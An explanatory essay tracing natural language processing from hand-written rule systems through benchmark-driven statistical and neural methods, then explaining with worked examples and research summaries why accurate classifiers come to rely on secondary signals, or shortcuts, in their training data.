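# How predictive language models come to rely on secondary signals in their training data, and how that reliance is explained and audited

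## From programs meant to understand language to models that predict labels

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing one label from a fixed list. Spam filters are text classifiers, and so are programs that sort product reviews into favourable and unfavourable. Engineers now build most classifiers by training a model on texts that already have labels. A learning procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model to bring its outputs closer to those labels. The engineers then test the model on labelled texts that they kept out of training. The share it labels correctly is its held-out accuracy.

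High accuracy does not show how a model reaches its predictions. A review classifier can be right most of the time partly because it responds to something that tends to accompany praise in the collected reviews but isn't itself praise, such as a certain word or the length of the text. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language, have found many such cases and developed several ways to look for them, none fully satisfactory. The problem is newer than the field, because until about 1990 most NLP researchers wrote their programs' rules by hand, and those programs failed in other ways.

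### Rules written by hand

The field grew out of machine translation. Hirst (2013) dates its beginning to July 1949, when the American mathematician Warren Weaver circulated a memorandum proposing that machines translate through a logical structure he believed all languages share. Optimism was high after the first public demonstration in 1954 but ended in 1966, when an American committee known as ALPAC reported sobering findings. *Commercial Applications of Natural Language Processing* (Church and Rau, 1995) still cited the episode as a warning nearly thirty years later.

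The best-known program of the following period is SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at MIT around 1970. A user typed English sentences about a table of coloured blocks and pyramids that existed only inside the computer. SHRDLU parsed each sentence with a grammar that Winograd had written, turned the result into a short procedure, and ran that procedure against its record of where every block stood. Given an instruction to put the red block on the green one, it searched the record for objects that fitted the two descriptions, moved anything in the way, and carried out the instruction. It kept a log of its goals, so a user could ask why it had moved a block and get a true answer. If a phrase fitted two objects and the earlier conversation didn't show which was meant, it prompted the user to specify which one.

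People have argued ever since over whether this counts as "understanding", but anyone could find out how SHRDLU reached an answer, because Winograd had written down every step. The program could do nothing outside its table of blocks, however, and each new subject needed a new set of rules. Some researchers kept trying to write down general knowledge by hand, most ambitiously in the CYC project. Church and Liberman (2021) observe in *The Future of Computational Linguistics* that such projects tend to consume all the resources available.

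Researchers in those years judged a system by whether its demonstration impressed them, not by a score. *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues, 2023) collects the memories of senior researchers, who described a small community where everybody knew everybody. They recalled that the US defence research agency DARPA (at times called ARPA) funded their work without requiring deliverables, and that a good result was a demonstration of something no machine had done before.

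### Counting, and keeping score

Speech recognition was the first field to take a different approach. In *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, Jelinek (2009) recalls that only four people in IBM's speech group knew anything about speech when he took it over in the early 1970s. With little linguistic theory, the group used recordings and text to estimate how probable each word is given the words before it, and how probable a stretch of sound is given a word. The computer then used these estimates to pick the most likely sentence.

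The rest of the field followed around 1990. Church and Liberman remember that very few papers at the 1990 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) were statistical, and that a decade later nearly all were.

Funding had a good deal to do with this shift. Church (2011), in *A Pendulum Swung Too Far*, puts the worst years for artificial intelligence at 1974 to 1980 and 1987 to 1993, each slump following extravagant promises. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, describe a kind of pyramid scheme in which researchers ended each grant by declaring the promised problems solved and applying for money to attack something harder. When Church was writing a paper on part-of-speech tagging (marking each word as noun, verb and so on) in 1988, people told him that tagging and all of syntax were already solved. Charles Wayne, a programme manager at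 DARPA, restored funding in the mid-1980s by insisting on evaluation. Church and Hestness believe that no other kind of programme could have won funding in America at the time.

Wayne's arrangement became known as the common task method. *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing* (Cieri, Liberman and colleagues, 2022) lists its ingredients as shared objectives, data and evaluation methods. The organisers agreed a detailed definition of the task with the researchers and published it at the outset, along with scoring software. They released training data at the same time but held back the final test data. Every team then ran its system on the same unseen material. The organisers repeated this every year, and some researchers complained that it was like being back at school.

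A program can get every training example right by storing the examples and still be useless on new text. Testing on held-out data, meaning texts from the same source that the program has not seen, rules this out. It also makes results hard to fake and easy to compare, and it lets funders who know no linguistics see whether their money is achieving anything. In the 2010 obituary *Fred Jelinek*, Liberman ranked Jelinek's part in establishing competitive evaluation above his part in bringing statistics back, and both above his technical work. That order seems right, because neural networks have since replaced statistical methods, while researchers still score programs on held-out data. According to Church and Hestness, papers rarely included an evaluation section in the early 1990s but usually did ten years later.

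### Explaining and predicting

Statisticians were having a related argument. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, described nature as a black box that takes in input variables x and produces responses y. An analyst may want to predict y for some future x, or to learn how nature connects the two. Analysts in the "data modeling" culture assume a form for the inside of the box, such as y being a weighted sum of the inputs plus random noise, then estimate the weights and draw conclusions from them. Those in the "algorithmic modeling" culture treat the inside as unknown and look for any function of x that predicts y well. Breiman guessed that 98 per cent of statisticians belonged to the data modeling culture, and he thought this had harmed the profession.

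Breiman had come to this view as a consultant. In the mid-1970s the US Environmental Protection Agency wanted to tell from a compound's mass spectrum whether it contained chlorine. Mass spectra were cheap to obtain, but a trained chemist took a long time to interpret them. Breiman and his colleagues had spectra and known structures for 30,000 compounds, and they set 5,000 aside at random for testing. They used the other 25,000 to build a decision tree from a pool of 1,500 yes-or-no questions about a spectrum, and it reached 95 per cent accuracy both on compounds with chlorine and on compounds without. A project to forecast ozone in Los Angeles failed by the same standard. The team fitted its equations to five years of weather readings, but the equations raised too many false alarms when tried on the next two years.

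The ozone forecast was tested on years later than those in its training data. This was a harder test than the chlorine tree's, which used examples drawn at random from the same collection as its training examples. Most NLP benchmarks have also used randomly drawn test examples.

Breiman objected to data models because their conclusions are about the model's mechanism, which may have little to do with nature's. He described a study of sex discrimination in faculty salaries that regressed salary on gender and 25 measures of academic performance and found the gender coefficient significant at the 5 per cent level. He said the study persuaded everyone, though nobody had checked whether the equation suited the data. Two analysts can also fit different models to the same data, each passing the usual checks, and reach different conclusions about how the data were produced. Breiman wanted information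 about nature as well as predictions, and he thought an accurate black box was a better source of it. But his point about multiple models applies to black boxes too, since two equally accurate predictors can rely on different features of the input, and comparing their accuracy will not reveal the difference.

Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, defines explanatory modelling as the use of statistical models to test causal explanations, and predictive modelling as the application of a model to data to predict new observations. She lists NLP among the fields that concentrate on predictive modelling, with "only a slight and indirect relation to causal explanation". The two goals differ because theories concern constructs, such as trust or the perceived usefulness of a website, which researchers can't record directly. They record stand-ins instead, such as answers on a questionnaire.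 An explanatory modeller wants a function f, fitted to the stand-ins, that matches the causal function linking the constructs. A predictive modeller needs only an f that predicts new values of y accurately.

Shmueli shows where the goals conflict by means of a standard breakdown of squared error:

expected prediction error = Var(Y) + Bias² + Var(f̂(x))

Var(Y) is noise that no model can remove. Bias is the error from giving the model the wrong form, and Var(f̂(x)) is the error from estimating it on a limited sample. Someone testing a theory wants as little bias as possible, while someone making predictions wants to keep the total error small and will accept some bias in exchange for steadier estimates. Shmueli works through a case in which a wrong model predicts better than the correct one.

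She complains that much of social science neglects prediction. Of 1,072 papers in two leading information systems journals, she and a colleague found 52 empirical ones that made predictive claims, only seven of which tested those claims properly. NLP has the opposite imbalance. In her terms, a reviewer's liking for a film is a construct, and the star rating stands in for it. A classifier only has to predict that rating from the words of the review, whether or not it relies on the words that express liking.

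### Film reviews, 2002

*Thumbs up?*, a 2002 paper by Pang, Lee and Vaithyanathan, shows the change on a small scale. They tested whether a computer could tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. They took reviews from an internet newsgroup, used the reviewers' own ratings as labels, and selected 700 positive and 700 negative reviews, so that guessing would score 50 per cent. They deleted the ratings from the texts and limited the number of reviews per author to keep a few prolific writers from dominating. The limit also reduced the risk that a classifier would do well by recognising who was writing.

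Pang and colleagues tested the idea that people know which words express enthusiasm. They asked two graduate students in computer science to list words that indicate a positive or negative review, and built a simple program from each list that classified a review by whether it contained more positive or negative words. One student's list included "dazzling", "brilliant", "awful" and "hideous". The other's was longer and included "gripping", "badass", "cliched" and "boring". After a quick look at word counts in the whole collection, the researchers made their own list of seven positive and seven negative items. They also trained three standard learning methods on the reviews and scored them by three-fold cross-validation, training on two thirds of the reviews, testing on the remaining third, and rotating until each third had been used for testing.

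| How the cues were chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| First student's word list | 58% |
| Second student's word list | 64% |
| Researchers' list, helped by word counts | 69% |
| Naive Bayes, learned from the reviews | 81.0% |
| Maximum entropy, learned from the reviews | 80.4% |
| Support vector machine, learned from the reviews | 82.9% |

The learned classifiers had 16,165 words to work with, every one that occurred at least four times. The maximum entropy method gives each word a weight for each label. To classify a review d it adds up, for each label c, the weights λ of the words that occur in the review, and turns the sums into probabilities:

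P(c | d) = exp(sum of λ for the words present) / Z(d)

Z(d) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. A large weight means that the model treats the word as strong evidence for the label. The training procedure, not a person, sets the weights to fit how often each word occurs under each label in the training reviews, so a word's meaning affects the weights only through those counts.

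The contest was not quite fair to the students. Their lists were short, and the first student's program found the two sides tied in 75 per cent of reviews, mostly because none of the listed words occurred at all. Pang and colleagues accept that brevity was part of the trouble. It cannot be all of it, because the second student's seventeen words tied in 39 per cent of reviews, and the researchers' own list, with only fourteen items, tied in 16 per cent. (That list had an advantage of its own, as the counts behind it included the test reviews.)

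The hand-made list includes the question mark and the exclamation mark as negative cues and "still" as a positive one. Pang and colleagues doubted that anyone would have proposed "?" or "still" by introspection, though the reasons are easy to see afterwards. Annoyed reviewers ask what the director was thinking, and forgiving ones write that the film was, still, worth seeing. The paper prints no ranking of learned weights, so it is unknown how much weight the trained classifiers gave punctuation marks, but the marks were available to them because the researchers treated them as words. When the researchers restricted the classifiers to the 2,633 adjectives in the collection, the words one would expect to carry opinion, accuracy was between 75.1 and 77.7 per cent. With the 2,633 most frequent words of any kind, it was between 80.3 and 81.4 per cent, so some of the words that helped the classifiers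 were ones that a person would not think of as praise or blame.

Some methods still started from an idea of what praise is. In *Thumbs Up or Thumbs Down?*, also from 2002, Turney used no labelled reviews. He measured how much more strongly each phrase in a review was associated with the word "excellent" than with the word "poor", and took the average. The method's accuracy was 74 per cent over 410 reviews of four kinds, with 84 per cent for cars and 66 per cent for films. These figures can't be compared directly with those of Pang and colleagues, who used different reviews, but others went on to copy the trained classifier rather than Turney's method.

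Pang and colleagues were less pleased with their results than the paper's later fame might suggest, because the same methods passed 90 per cent at sorting some texts by topic. In the reviews, they kept finding writers who praise the cast and the plot at length and then say that the film fails, or who criticize a film harshly for a paragraph and then admit that they loved it. A classifier that only registers which words are present can't detect these reversals, which are obvious to a human reader. The researchers thought the next step was to identify which sentences are about the film itself, which requires some analysis of how the parts of a text relate to each other.

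### Understanding as a label

By the mid-2000s the field had found a way to test understanding with questions that have one-word answers, like whether a reviewer liked a film. Someone who understands a passage can tell what follows from it, so one can test a system by showing it a passage and a second sentence and asking whether the second follows. The first shared task in recognising textual entailment, as this problem was called, took place in 2005. It later became more commonly known as natural language inference (NLI). The system receives a premise and a hypothesis and must classify the premise as entailing the hypothesis, contradicting it, or being neutral towards it. For example, the premise "a woman is playing the violin on a stage" entails that somebody is making music, contradicts the claim that the stage is empty, and is neutral towards the claim that the woman plays for a living.

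The early collections were small, but in 2015 researchers at Stanford released one with about 570,000 sentence pairs. They showed photo captions to paid online workers and asked for one sentence that was certainly true, one that might be true and one that was certainly false. The collection was large enough to train a neural network, but many of the labels later turned out to be predictable from the workers' habits of phrasing. GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) followed in 2018, with nine tasks and one average score. Eight of the tasks require a label. Four of those are NLI in form or have been recast as NLI, and one is the older task of judging whether a sentence from a film review is positive. The ninth requires a number for how similar two sentences are. Unlike SHRDLU, a system could be tested on language understanding without a table of blocks, a goal or anyone to talk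 to.

Entailment is a reasonable test of understanding because it calls on word meaning, grammar and knowledge of the world. A system that could label any pair correctly would arguably understand a lot. But a system that correctly labels the pairs in the collection may fail on others. Church and Liberman note that benchmarks like GLUE test a system from the outside, as a whole. Software engineers do that too, but they also test the parts.

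The systems that did best on GLUE came from a change in training. Someone building a classifier in 2002 had only the labelled examples to train on. BERT, which Google released in 2018, was first trained on a large amount of ordinary, unlabelled text. Google's researchers hid some of the words and trained a neural network to predict them, so the missing words served as labels. To turn a pretrained model like this into a classifier, an engineer adds a small output layer and continues training the model briefly on labelled examples of the task, a stage called fine-tuning. Systems built this way were so much better than earlier ones that within little more than a year they were scoring above GLUE's estimate of human performance, and GLUE's creators had to release a harder version.

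With pretraining, people also stopped choosing the features themselves. In 2002, researchers still chose the inputs, such as single words, pairs of words, or adjectives, and could list them. Church and Liberman quote Yann LeCun, one of the founders of modern neural networks, as saying that "end to end" training attracted him because the features emerge from the learning and nobody has to engineer them. Finding out what those features are therefore requires studying the trained model. Because many classifiers now begin as the same pretrained model, they may share its tendencies.

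Larger models made even fine-tuning optional. From about 2020, a user could describe the task in a sentence or two, perhaps with a few examples, and have a general-purpose language model write the label as the next word of the text. When this trend was just starting, Church and Hestness compared it to computer chips, where the maker spreads the cost of one expensive general design over many uses. The trend also changed what a held-out test can establish. Pang and colleagues set aside a third of their reviews for testing, so they knew their classifier had not been trained on them, but the training text of a large language model covers a sizeable part of the internet and may well include the test.

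### What happened to the research

Gururaja and colleagues give the fullest account of how researchers experienced this shift. Between November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out, and May 2023, they interviewed 26 researchers for about an hour each on how the field had changed during their careers. They found participants partly by asking each one to recommend others, and aimed for variety in career stage and research area. In the final sample, 69 per cent were from universities and 31 per cent from industry. They sorted the transcripts by theme, revising the themes as they went. To check people's memories, they also analysed 77,235 papers from the ACL's archive, covering 1980 to 2022.

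According to the archive, the number of people publishing at ACL venues rose from 715 in 1980 to 17,829 in 2022. In 2021, 46.7 per cent of papers cited BERT. Only two other papers have ever passed 20 per cent in a single year. The paper that introduced the transformer, the kind of neural network on which BERT is built, reached 27 per cent in 2021, and one on word vectors reached 21 per cent in 2019. As Gururaja and colleagues point out, citing BERT doesn't show that the researchers used it.

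Older participants dated the change in manners to the late 1990s and early 2000s. The field had become too big to rely on personal acquaintance, and the Penn Treebank, a large collection of parsed sentences from 1993, had given researchers a shared benchmark. One participant said that Anthony Tether, who became director of DARPA in 2001, had replaced grants for wild ideas with yearly measurements; others credited Wayne with the change. Views of the present were more mixed. Nearly all participants found benchmarks insufficient, but many still found them necessary. One remarked that a typical paper has to aim first for another two per cent and a bold number in the table. Some said that improved scores are the only results reviewers accept without further argument, which steers researchers towards problems that have benchmarks. Participants from industry added that most academic benchmarks don't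 correspond to a real task. Part-of-speech tagging had occupied researchers for about twenty years, whereas a new benchmark now lasts a few years or a few months. One participant named 2020 as the year classification was solved. When pressed on what "solved" meant, most said that a dataset can be solved but a problem rarely or never can.

These recollections come from 26 people, nearly all working in the United States and all with at least three publications. The group doesn't include people who left the field in disgust, which makes it more striking that one participant described colleagues in linguistics departments giving up on NLP because the focus on machine learning had alienated them. Church and Liberman see a similar shift in the curriculum, where computational linguistics courses drop older topics to make room for current methods.

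There is still a strong case for the shift. Church and Hestness recall that before it, schools quarrelled, and reviewers gave high marks to papers from their own school and low marks to the rest. Much of that ended when researchers began comparing methods by numerical scores, because a student with a better method could now win against a professor with a bigger name. Several of Gururaja and colleagues' participants valued benchmarks for similar reasons, one because they brought people together to compare ideas, another because they let the field drop methods whose main merit was elegance. Above all, the new systems worked. They translate, transcribe and search for very large numbers of people, which no hand-written program ever did for open-ended text.

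The standard complaint is that scores rose without a matching gain in understanding of language or of the systems. Church, who had done as much as anyone to bring about the shift to statistical methods, worried by 2017 that the literature was becoming "a giant leaderboard" on which insight counted for nothing. Hovy objected in *Where next?*, a set of slides for a panel discussion, that conference papers explain how to do something but not why it matters. *Computational Linguistics and Deep Learning*, an essay published in Nautilus magazine when neural networks had brought only modest gains on language, was calmer. It argued that the field exists to study the problems of language, whichever learning method is ahead, and that those problems will not go away. In a 2017 debate, LeCun responded to arguments of this kind by asking whether people wanted the system they could explain or the one that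 worked.

This is a good debating point, but it assumes we know the system works. Church and Hestness report that Jack Godfrey, a colleague in speech research, observed a large gap between how systems do in academic contests and how they do on the tasks that sponsors care about. If scores on held-out texts perfectly predicted success in use, explanation would be optional. Serrano (2024), in *Experiment Design for Hypotheses About How NLP Models Work*, argues that tests will always miss some behaviour, because nobody can write down everything they want from a model and turn it into test data, and that knowing how the model works lets us say something about inputs nobody tried.

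That is roughly the reasoning behind interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained models and what they respond to. By 2020 the field was large enough that three major conferences, including ACL, held tutorials on it that year. Gururaja and colleagues' participants described a cycle that helps explain the timing. After a breakthrough, researchers rush to publish papers applying the new method to everything, and once the easy results run out, they turn to its flaws.

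### Secondary signals and reliance

Suppose a company trains a classifier to sort restaurant reviews into favourable and unfavourable, using a few thousand reviews with star ratings, and the word "ambiance" appears mostly in the favourable ones. Perhaps people who mention it have usually had a pleasant evening. The word itself expresses no opinion, and a reviewer can just as well write that the ambiance was dreadful. In this collection "ambiance" is a secondary signal, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is meant to measure, which here is whether the writer liked the restaurant. Researchers also call such features shortcuts, spurious correlations, artifacts or confounds.

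Counting words in the reviews is enough to show that "ambiance" goes with praise, but not that a model relies on the word. A model relies on it if adding the word to a review or removing it changes the predicted score, even though the writer's opinion is the same. Two models trained on these reviews could differ in this reliance and still have the same held-out accuracy, because the held-out reviews come from the same source and the word goes with praise there too. The difference would appear after a distribution shift, a change between the training data and the data the model is used on. For example, the company might start using the model in a city where reviewers mention the ambiance mainly to complain about the noise.

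An explanation of a model's prediction is faithful if it reports what the model actually used, whether or not it looks reasonable to a person. Suppose a model marks "Lovely ambiance, cold soup, we left early" as favourable, and somebody wants to know why. The answer that the reviewer wrote "lovely" will satisfy most people, but it is wrong if it was "ambiance" that moved the score. Serrano, following an argument by Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg, warns that showing explanations to human judges cannot settle whether the explanations are faithful, since it only reveals what people make of them. SHRDLU could give a faithful answer about its blocks by looking up the goal in its log, but a trained classifier has only its weights and keeps no such log.

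## Why an accurate model uses incidental correlations

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 restaurant reviews, half are favourable. The word "ambiance" occurs in 95 per cent of the favourable reviews and 5 per cent of the unfavourable ones, so its presence suggests a favourable review and its absence an unfavourable one. The wording of the opinion indicates the correct label in 90 per cent of reviews. It misleads in the other 10 per cent because some reviewers are sarcastic and others praise the bread at length before giving an unfavourable verdict. The two clues are independent given the label, so a favourable review with misleading wording is as likely as any other favourable review to contain the word "ambiance". The reviews then divide as follows.

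| Which clue points to the correct label | Reviews |
|---|---|
| Both | 855 |
| Only "ambiance" | 95 |
| Only the wording of the opinion | 45 |
| Neither | 5 |

By Bayes' rule, the presence of "ambiance" multiplies the odds of a favourable review by 0.95/0.05, or 19. Unfavourable wording multiplies the odds of an unfavourable review by 0.90/0.10, or 9. If a review mentions the ambiance and sounds unfavourable, the odds are 19 to 9 that the writer liked the place, a probability of 68 per cent. The same calculation applies in reverse to a review that sounds favourable and never mentions the ambiance. The best possible predictor therefore uses the presence or absence of the word to decide all 140 conflicts, and gets 95 of them right. Its held-out accuracy is 95 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for a program that uses only the opinion.

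In a city where "ambiance" appears in half the reviews of each kind, the predictor's accuracy drops to 50 per cent, which is no better than chance. Predicting from the opinion alone would still be 90 per cent accurate.

The model relies on "ambiance" even though training worked correctly. A learner with unlimited data and no biases of its own would also rely on the word, and more reviews from the same source would only confirm that it is predictive. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a similar trade-off for regression models, in which relying on an incidental feature can lower the error on test data from the same source. The training objective can reward such reliance. Getting a model to ignore the word requires a goal besides accuracy on data like the training data.

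The outcome depends on the figures. If the wording were right 96 per cent of the time, its odds would be 24 to 1 and the best predictor would follow it whenever the two cues conflicted, although "ambiance" would still shift the predicted probability. If the wording were always right, "ambiance" would add no information and the best predictor would ignore it. Trained models often rely on such a cue even then, and the odds don't explain why.

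### Cues that are easy to learn

In many tasks, a shortcut doesn't improve prediction on the training data. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) study this harder case in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. They point out that the usual explanations, including one by Geirhos and colleagues (2020), assume that the shortcut does improve prediction, as "ambiance" does above. For example, hair colour alone determines whether the person in a photograph is blond, yet classifiers trained to recognise blond hair also come to depend on the person's gender.

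Puli and colleagues trained a linear model, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results, on 1,000 artificial examples. Each example is a list of 300 numbers. One is the label itself, +1 or −1. Another is a shortcut, +10 or −10, whose sign matches the label in 90 per cent of the training examples. The other 298 are random noise. The researchers then tested the model on 1,000 other examples in which the shortcut's sign matched the label only 10 per cent of the time. The model scored 100 per cent on the training examples but less than 40 per cent on the test, although it could have scored 100 per cent on both by using only the number that is the label.

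The reason lies in how the usual training method chooses among the many sets of weights that fit the data. For an example with label y and model score f(x), the standard loss is

log(1 + exp(−y f(x)))

The product y f(x) is the margin, or how far the score lies on the correct side of zero. The loss keeps shrinking as margins grow but never reaches zero. Gradient descent reduces the loss by repeatedly making small changes to the weights. When a linear model can separate the two labels perfectly, this procedure tends towards, up to an overall scale, the weights with the smallest sum of squares that give every training example a margin of at least 1.

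The model can use the shortcut with smaller weights. Because the shortcut's values are ten times larger, a weight of 0.1 on it changes the score as much as a weight of 1 on the feature that is always right. The shortcut gives the right answer for nine examples in ten. The model can fit the exceptions through their noise, since 298 random numbers identify an example almost uniquely, and weights tuned to the noise in a few examples hardly affect the others. Puli and colleagues prove that the trained model will depend more on the shortcut than on the perfect feature if the exceptions are few enough and both the scale of the shortcut and the number of noise features are large enough. The model will then do no better than chance on new exceptions. This can happen even when the model is not oversized, and the one in the experiment had far fewer weights than training examples.

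Much of the effect depends on the factor of 10, which Puli and colleagues chose to imitate cues that models pick up early. Nobody can directly measure a corresponding factor for a word in a review, but the account can still be tested on real text, because it predicts that a loss which stops rewarding large margins should reduce the reliance. The researchers tried four such losses on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled toxic or not, in which mentions of demographic groups correlate with the label. They divided the comments into 16 groups by label and by the identity mentioned, and recorded worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. It rose from 60.1 per cent with the standard loss to between 67.8 and 69.9 per cent. These are averages over only two runs, and the researchers used group labels to choose their settings. Without those labels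 the gain was smaller, from 60.7 per cent to between 65.6 and 67.8. The loss function seems to account for part of the reliance but not all of it, since the model still misclassified almost a third of the worst group.

A cue can also be easy to learn because the rule behind it is simple. "Good" is praise and "not good" is a complaint, while "bad" is a complaint and "not bad" is mild praise. A model has to learn how the adjective and the negation combine, because neither is enough to determine the sentiment alone. Logicians call this pattern exclusive or (XOR). *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses what happens when a model can either learn an XOR rule or use a single feature that usually gives the same answer.

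LaBonte and Muthukumar study inputs that are strings of d values, each +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two values differ, a rule called XOR. The third value is a shortcut that matches the label except in a fraction λ of examples, and the remaining values are noise. They train a small two-layer neural network by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights on one batch of examples at a time. Earlier work had established roughly how many examples such a network needs to learn XOR without a shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that with about that many examples, the network learns the shortcut instead when one is present. As d grows, its accuracy tends to 100 per cent on examples where the shortcut matches the label and to zero on the exceptions.

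The result occurs because the network learns the shortcut first. The weights on the shortcut grow exponentially almost from the start, since a single feature that agrees with the label consistently pushes them in one direction. The network soon classifies most examples with a large margin. These examples contribute little to further updates, so learning slows while the weights for the XOR rule are still tiny.

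The theorem makes the extreme assumption that the exceptions become vanishingly rare as d grows. When the exceptions stay at a fixed share, LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns XOR too, while keeping the shortcut. Popular methods for repairing a model assume that it already contains the proper feature and only needs to give it more weight. That may be true in ordinary cases but false when the correlation was nearly perfect.

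### Storing the exceptions

A model with spare capacity can reach zero training error even with a poor rule, by storing the examples the rule gets wrong. In the thousand reviews, a model that follows "ambiance" has to store 50 exceptions, compared with 100 for a model that follows the opinion. If training favours solutions that store less, it will again favour the model that follows "ambiance".

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, give this explanation for a surprising pattern in image classifiers. They trained models of increasing size on two tasks. One was to tell blond from other hair in photographs of celebrities, where blond men are rare. The other was to tell waterbirds from landbirds in images where most waterbirds appear against water. To counter these correlations, they gave each group, meaning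 each combination of label and incidental feature, equal total weight in training. As the models grew, average test error fell, but error on the worst-classified group rose. On the hair task, the smallest model misclassified 25.6 per cent of the worst group, while the largest models misclassified more than 60 per cent, although they fitted every training example. On the bird task, the best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6 per cent, and no model large enough to fit the whole training set got below 42.4 per cent.

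To find out whether the incidental feature was responsible, Sagawa and colleagues built artificial data with the same pattern. Increasing model size no longer hurt performance when they replaced that feature with noise, or when they made exceptions as common as ordinary cases. In the original version, the large models had fitted the exceptions perfectly in training but still failed on new ones, as one would expect if they had memorised them. Giving exceptions more weight then does little good, because a memorised example already has almost no loss to multiply. Discarding common examples until the groups were equal in size worked much better. A large model trained on the remaining data, under 5 per cent of the total, did about as well as a small one trained on all of it.

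This evidence comes from photographs and simulations, and from training methods meant to correct the imbalance. Without the correction, worst-group error was high at every model size. The experiments do not establish that larger language models rely more on incidental cues, because larger models also learn more about language from pretraining, which none of the experiments varied.

Sometimes the training data contain no exceptions to an incidental correlation. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) includes an experiment very close to the restaurant example. The researchers trained a model on 4,038 restaurant reviews from a public collection, keeping only favourable reviews that mention the ambiance and unfavourable ones that don't. The rules "favourable if it mentions the ambiance" and "favourable if the writer liked the place" both label all of these reviews correctly.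 The model learned to predict a favourable label when a review mentions the ambiance. Only counterexamples can expose this, and the researchers had 4,279 of them.

Researchers call a problem like this underspecified. The data fit several predictors equally well, and which one training produces depends on other factors, such as the order in which the model learns features or the random values its weights start from. Ordinary datasets are also underspecified, though less obviously. Distinguishing a rule about negation from a rule about single words requires a pair of texts that differ only by a "not" and have opposite labels. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) point out in *Competency Problems* that random samples almost never contain such pairs. A function whose output seldom changes when one word changes can then fit the sample perfectly, and a learning algorithm that favours simple functions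 will produce it even if the true rule is far more sensitive to such changes.

### When a single word predicts the label

Gardner and colleagues have a radical proposal about which correlations to count as spurious: all the simple ones. They call a task a competency problem if no single feature carries information about the label. With two labels, this means

p(y | xᵢ) = 0.5 for every feature xᵢ

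where xᵢ might be the presence of a particular word. "Amazing" does occur mostly in favourable film reviews. But a competent reader knows that it can also occur in a sarcastic review or after "far from", and wouldn't decide on that word alone. The correlation, in their view, tells us how often people use a word in film reviews, and little about whether a machine understands one. They concede that an engineer who only wants accurate labels should exploit it.

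They then argue that people who collect data will break this condition almost inevitably. Imagine someone drawing examples from a perfectly balanced source. Whenever an example contains the word "amazing" and has a negative label, the collector finds it odd and rejects it with probability r. Of the examples with "amazing", the collector keeps all the positive ones and a share 1 − r of the equally numerous negative ones. The proportion of positive labels among those kept is therefore

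1 / (2 − r)

With r at 0.2, this is 56 per cent. A larger collection makes the skew easier to tell from chance but doesn't bring the figure back to 50, because the collector keeps rejecting at the same rate. Gardner and colleagues offer rejection as a rough model of the result of many different biases, including instructions that make workers think of particular words. They don't claim that anyone builds a dataset this way.

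The argument leads to a simple test. Suppose a word occurs n times, and a proportion p̂ of those occurrences come with a certain label. If the word carried no information, the expected proportion would be p₀, which is one third when there are three equally common labels. The test statistic is

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

The denominator is the typical size of a chance deviation. If 45 per cent of a word's occurrences are in examples labelled "contradiction", z is 7.8 when the word occurs 1,000 times and 1.75 when it occurs 50 times. Gardner and colleagues applied the test to SNLI, the Stanford inference collection of 2015, in which a model can do well above chance from the hypothesis alone. Some of the 28,000 different words they tested would seem correlated with a label by chance, so they divided their significance level of 0.01 by 28,000. This puts the threshold at a z of about 5,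 which the word in the example passes with 1,000 occurrences but not with 50.

Earlier studies ranked words by how strongly they correlate with a label, which brings out striking cases such as "nobody" in contradictions. The z test also finds common words whose correlation with a label is too slight to notice by eye. In SNLI, "for" and "to" have the two highest scores for the neutral label, and "there" has the highest score for entailment.

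To check whether models rely on such words, the researchers fine-tuned ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, on SNLI and gave it single-word inputs, leaving either the premise or the hypothesis empty. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z to the 50 with the lowest. The model gave the label a higher probability after high-z words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. For a similar model trained on a much smaller inference dataset, the difference was 2.2 points. One-word inputs are nothing like what the models saw in training, as Gardner and colleagues acknowledge, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to whole sentences.

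Another limitation, shared by all significance tests, is that with enough data the test will flag even a tiny skew. A word that goes with one label 34 per cent of the time, against an expected 33.3, will clear the threshold once it has occurred about 125,000 times, but this hardly seems an important flaw in a dataset. The z score measures how sure we can be that a skew exists, while how much the word helps a model predict the label depends on the size of the skew.

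### Changing the word and changing the label

Other researchers accepted the statistics but objected to the definition of "spurious." Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, uses a miniature grammar to separate two questions that the term conflates: whether a word predicts the label, and whether changing the word would change the correct label.

Each sentence in his example has a food, a verb and a description, as in "the pizza was delicious". The sentiment depends on the verb and the description, not the food. But the grammar may produce favourable sentences about pizza and unfavourable ones about sushi more often than the reverse. A number α between −1 and 1 controls this imbalance. Each of the two common combinations has probability (1 + α)/4 and each of the two rare ones (1 − α)/4, so a sentence about pizza is favourable with probability (1 + α)/2, or 80 per cent when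 α is 0.6. Like "ambiance", "pizza" helps predict the sentiment but does not cause it, since replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in any given sentence leaves the sentiment unchanged.

A word can also affect the label without being correlated with it. If "was delicious", "wasn't disappointing", "was disappointing" and "wasn't delicious" are equally common in a dataset, each verb and each adjective occurs equally often under both labels, so the z test of Gardner and colleagues detects no correlation. Yet changing either the verb or the adjective reverses the label every time.

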